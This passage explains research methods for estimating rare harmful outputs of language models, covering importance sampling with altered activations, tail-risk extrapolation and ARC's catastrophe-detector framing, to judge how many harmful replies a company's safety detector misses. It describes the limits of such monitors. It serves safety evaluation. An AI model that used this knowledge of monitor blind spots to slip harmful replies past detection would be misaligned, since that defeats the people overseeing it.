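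Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for requests about dangerous substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer to each request. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They didn't test what happens when the prompts in use differ from the test prompts, which is the company's problem with biased labels.

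To forecast misses this way, the company would need test prompts drawn from real use, enough of them with a measurable probability of an unflagged harmful reply, and a way to recognise harmful replies that doesn't depend on the detector. It would also have to forecast the total over all prompts as well as the riskiest one. Even a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten would leave recall very uncertain. If the detector caught 90 harmful replies and the forecast was ten misses, the true number of misses could be anywhere from 1 to 100, and recall anywhere from 47% to 99%.

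Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt with fewer samples. They alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful reply that the altered model is 100 times as likely to produce therefore counts as one hundredth of a reply. This technique, importance sampling, follows the same logic as the weights in a directed audit. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

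Both sets of estimates relied on the same automatic judge of harm, so their agreement doesn't show whether the judge was right. To measure misses, the company would need a judge that recognises the harmful replies its detector overlooks. The altered model would also have to produce enough of those replies. If it mostly wrote openly harmful ones, a few disguised replies with very large weights would dominate the estimate. The result would apply to only one prompt, so the company would still need a representative sample of prompts.

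The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an example of it. The group's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, each of which is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. A more general method describes the activations in each layer with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve with known averages and correlations, and calculates how the next layer transforms it. At the time of writing, the group had not yet outperformed importance sampling with this approach.

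Wu and Hilton (2024) reached a similar result with small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that led to a rare output, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to this test with models of one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes a given rare token the model's top choice, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For the rarest tokens, the methods that search for inputs often found no input that produced the token, and so gave an estimate of zero. The earlier extrapolation method tended to overestimate.

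Their own method raises a threshold in steps. At each step, it keeps the internal states that pass and generates variations of them. It then multiplies together the shares that passed at each step, so six steps that each keep a tenth would give an estimate of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method had the lowest error on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method did better because its errors were overestimates. A company estimating missed harm might well prefer to overestimate it.

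The Alignment Research Center's most recent work is more encouraging, though further from practical use. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated the average outputs of simple neural networks without running any inputs through them. With four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods outperformed sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage was larger for rarer events. But the networks had random, untrained weights, and the inputs came from a bell-shaped distribution.

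To measure a detector's misses, these methods would have to work on trained language models that write whole replies. They would also need a mathematical description of the prompts that users send and a program that decides whether a reply is harmful. The Alignment Research Center assumes such a program, which it calls a catastrophe detector, and says nobody knows how to build one with the required properties. The company couldn't use its own detector as this program, because the estimated number of misses would be zero by definition.
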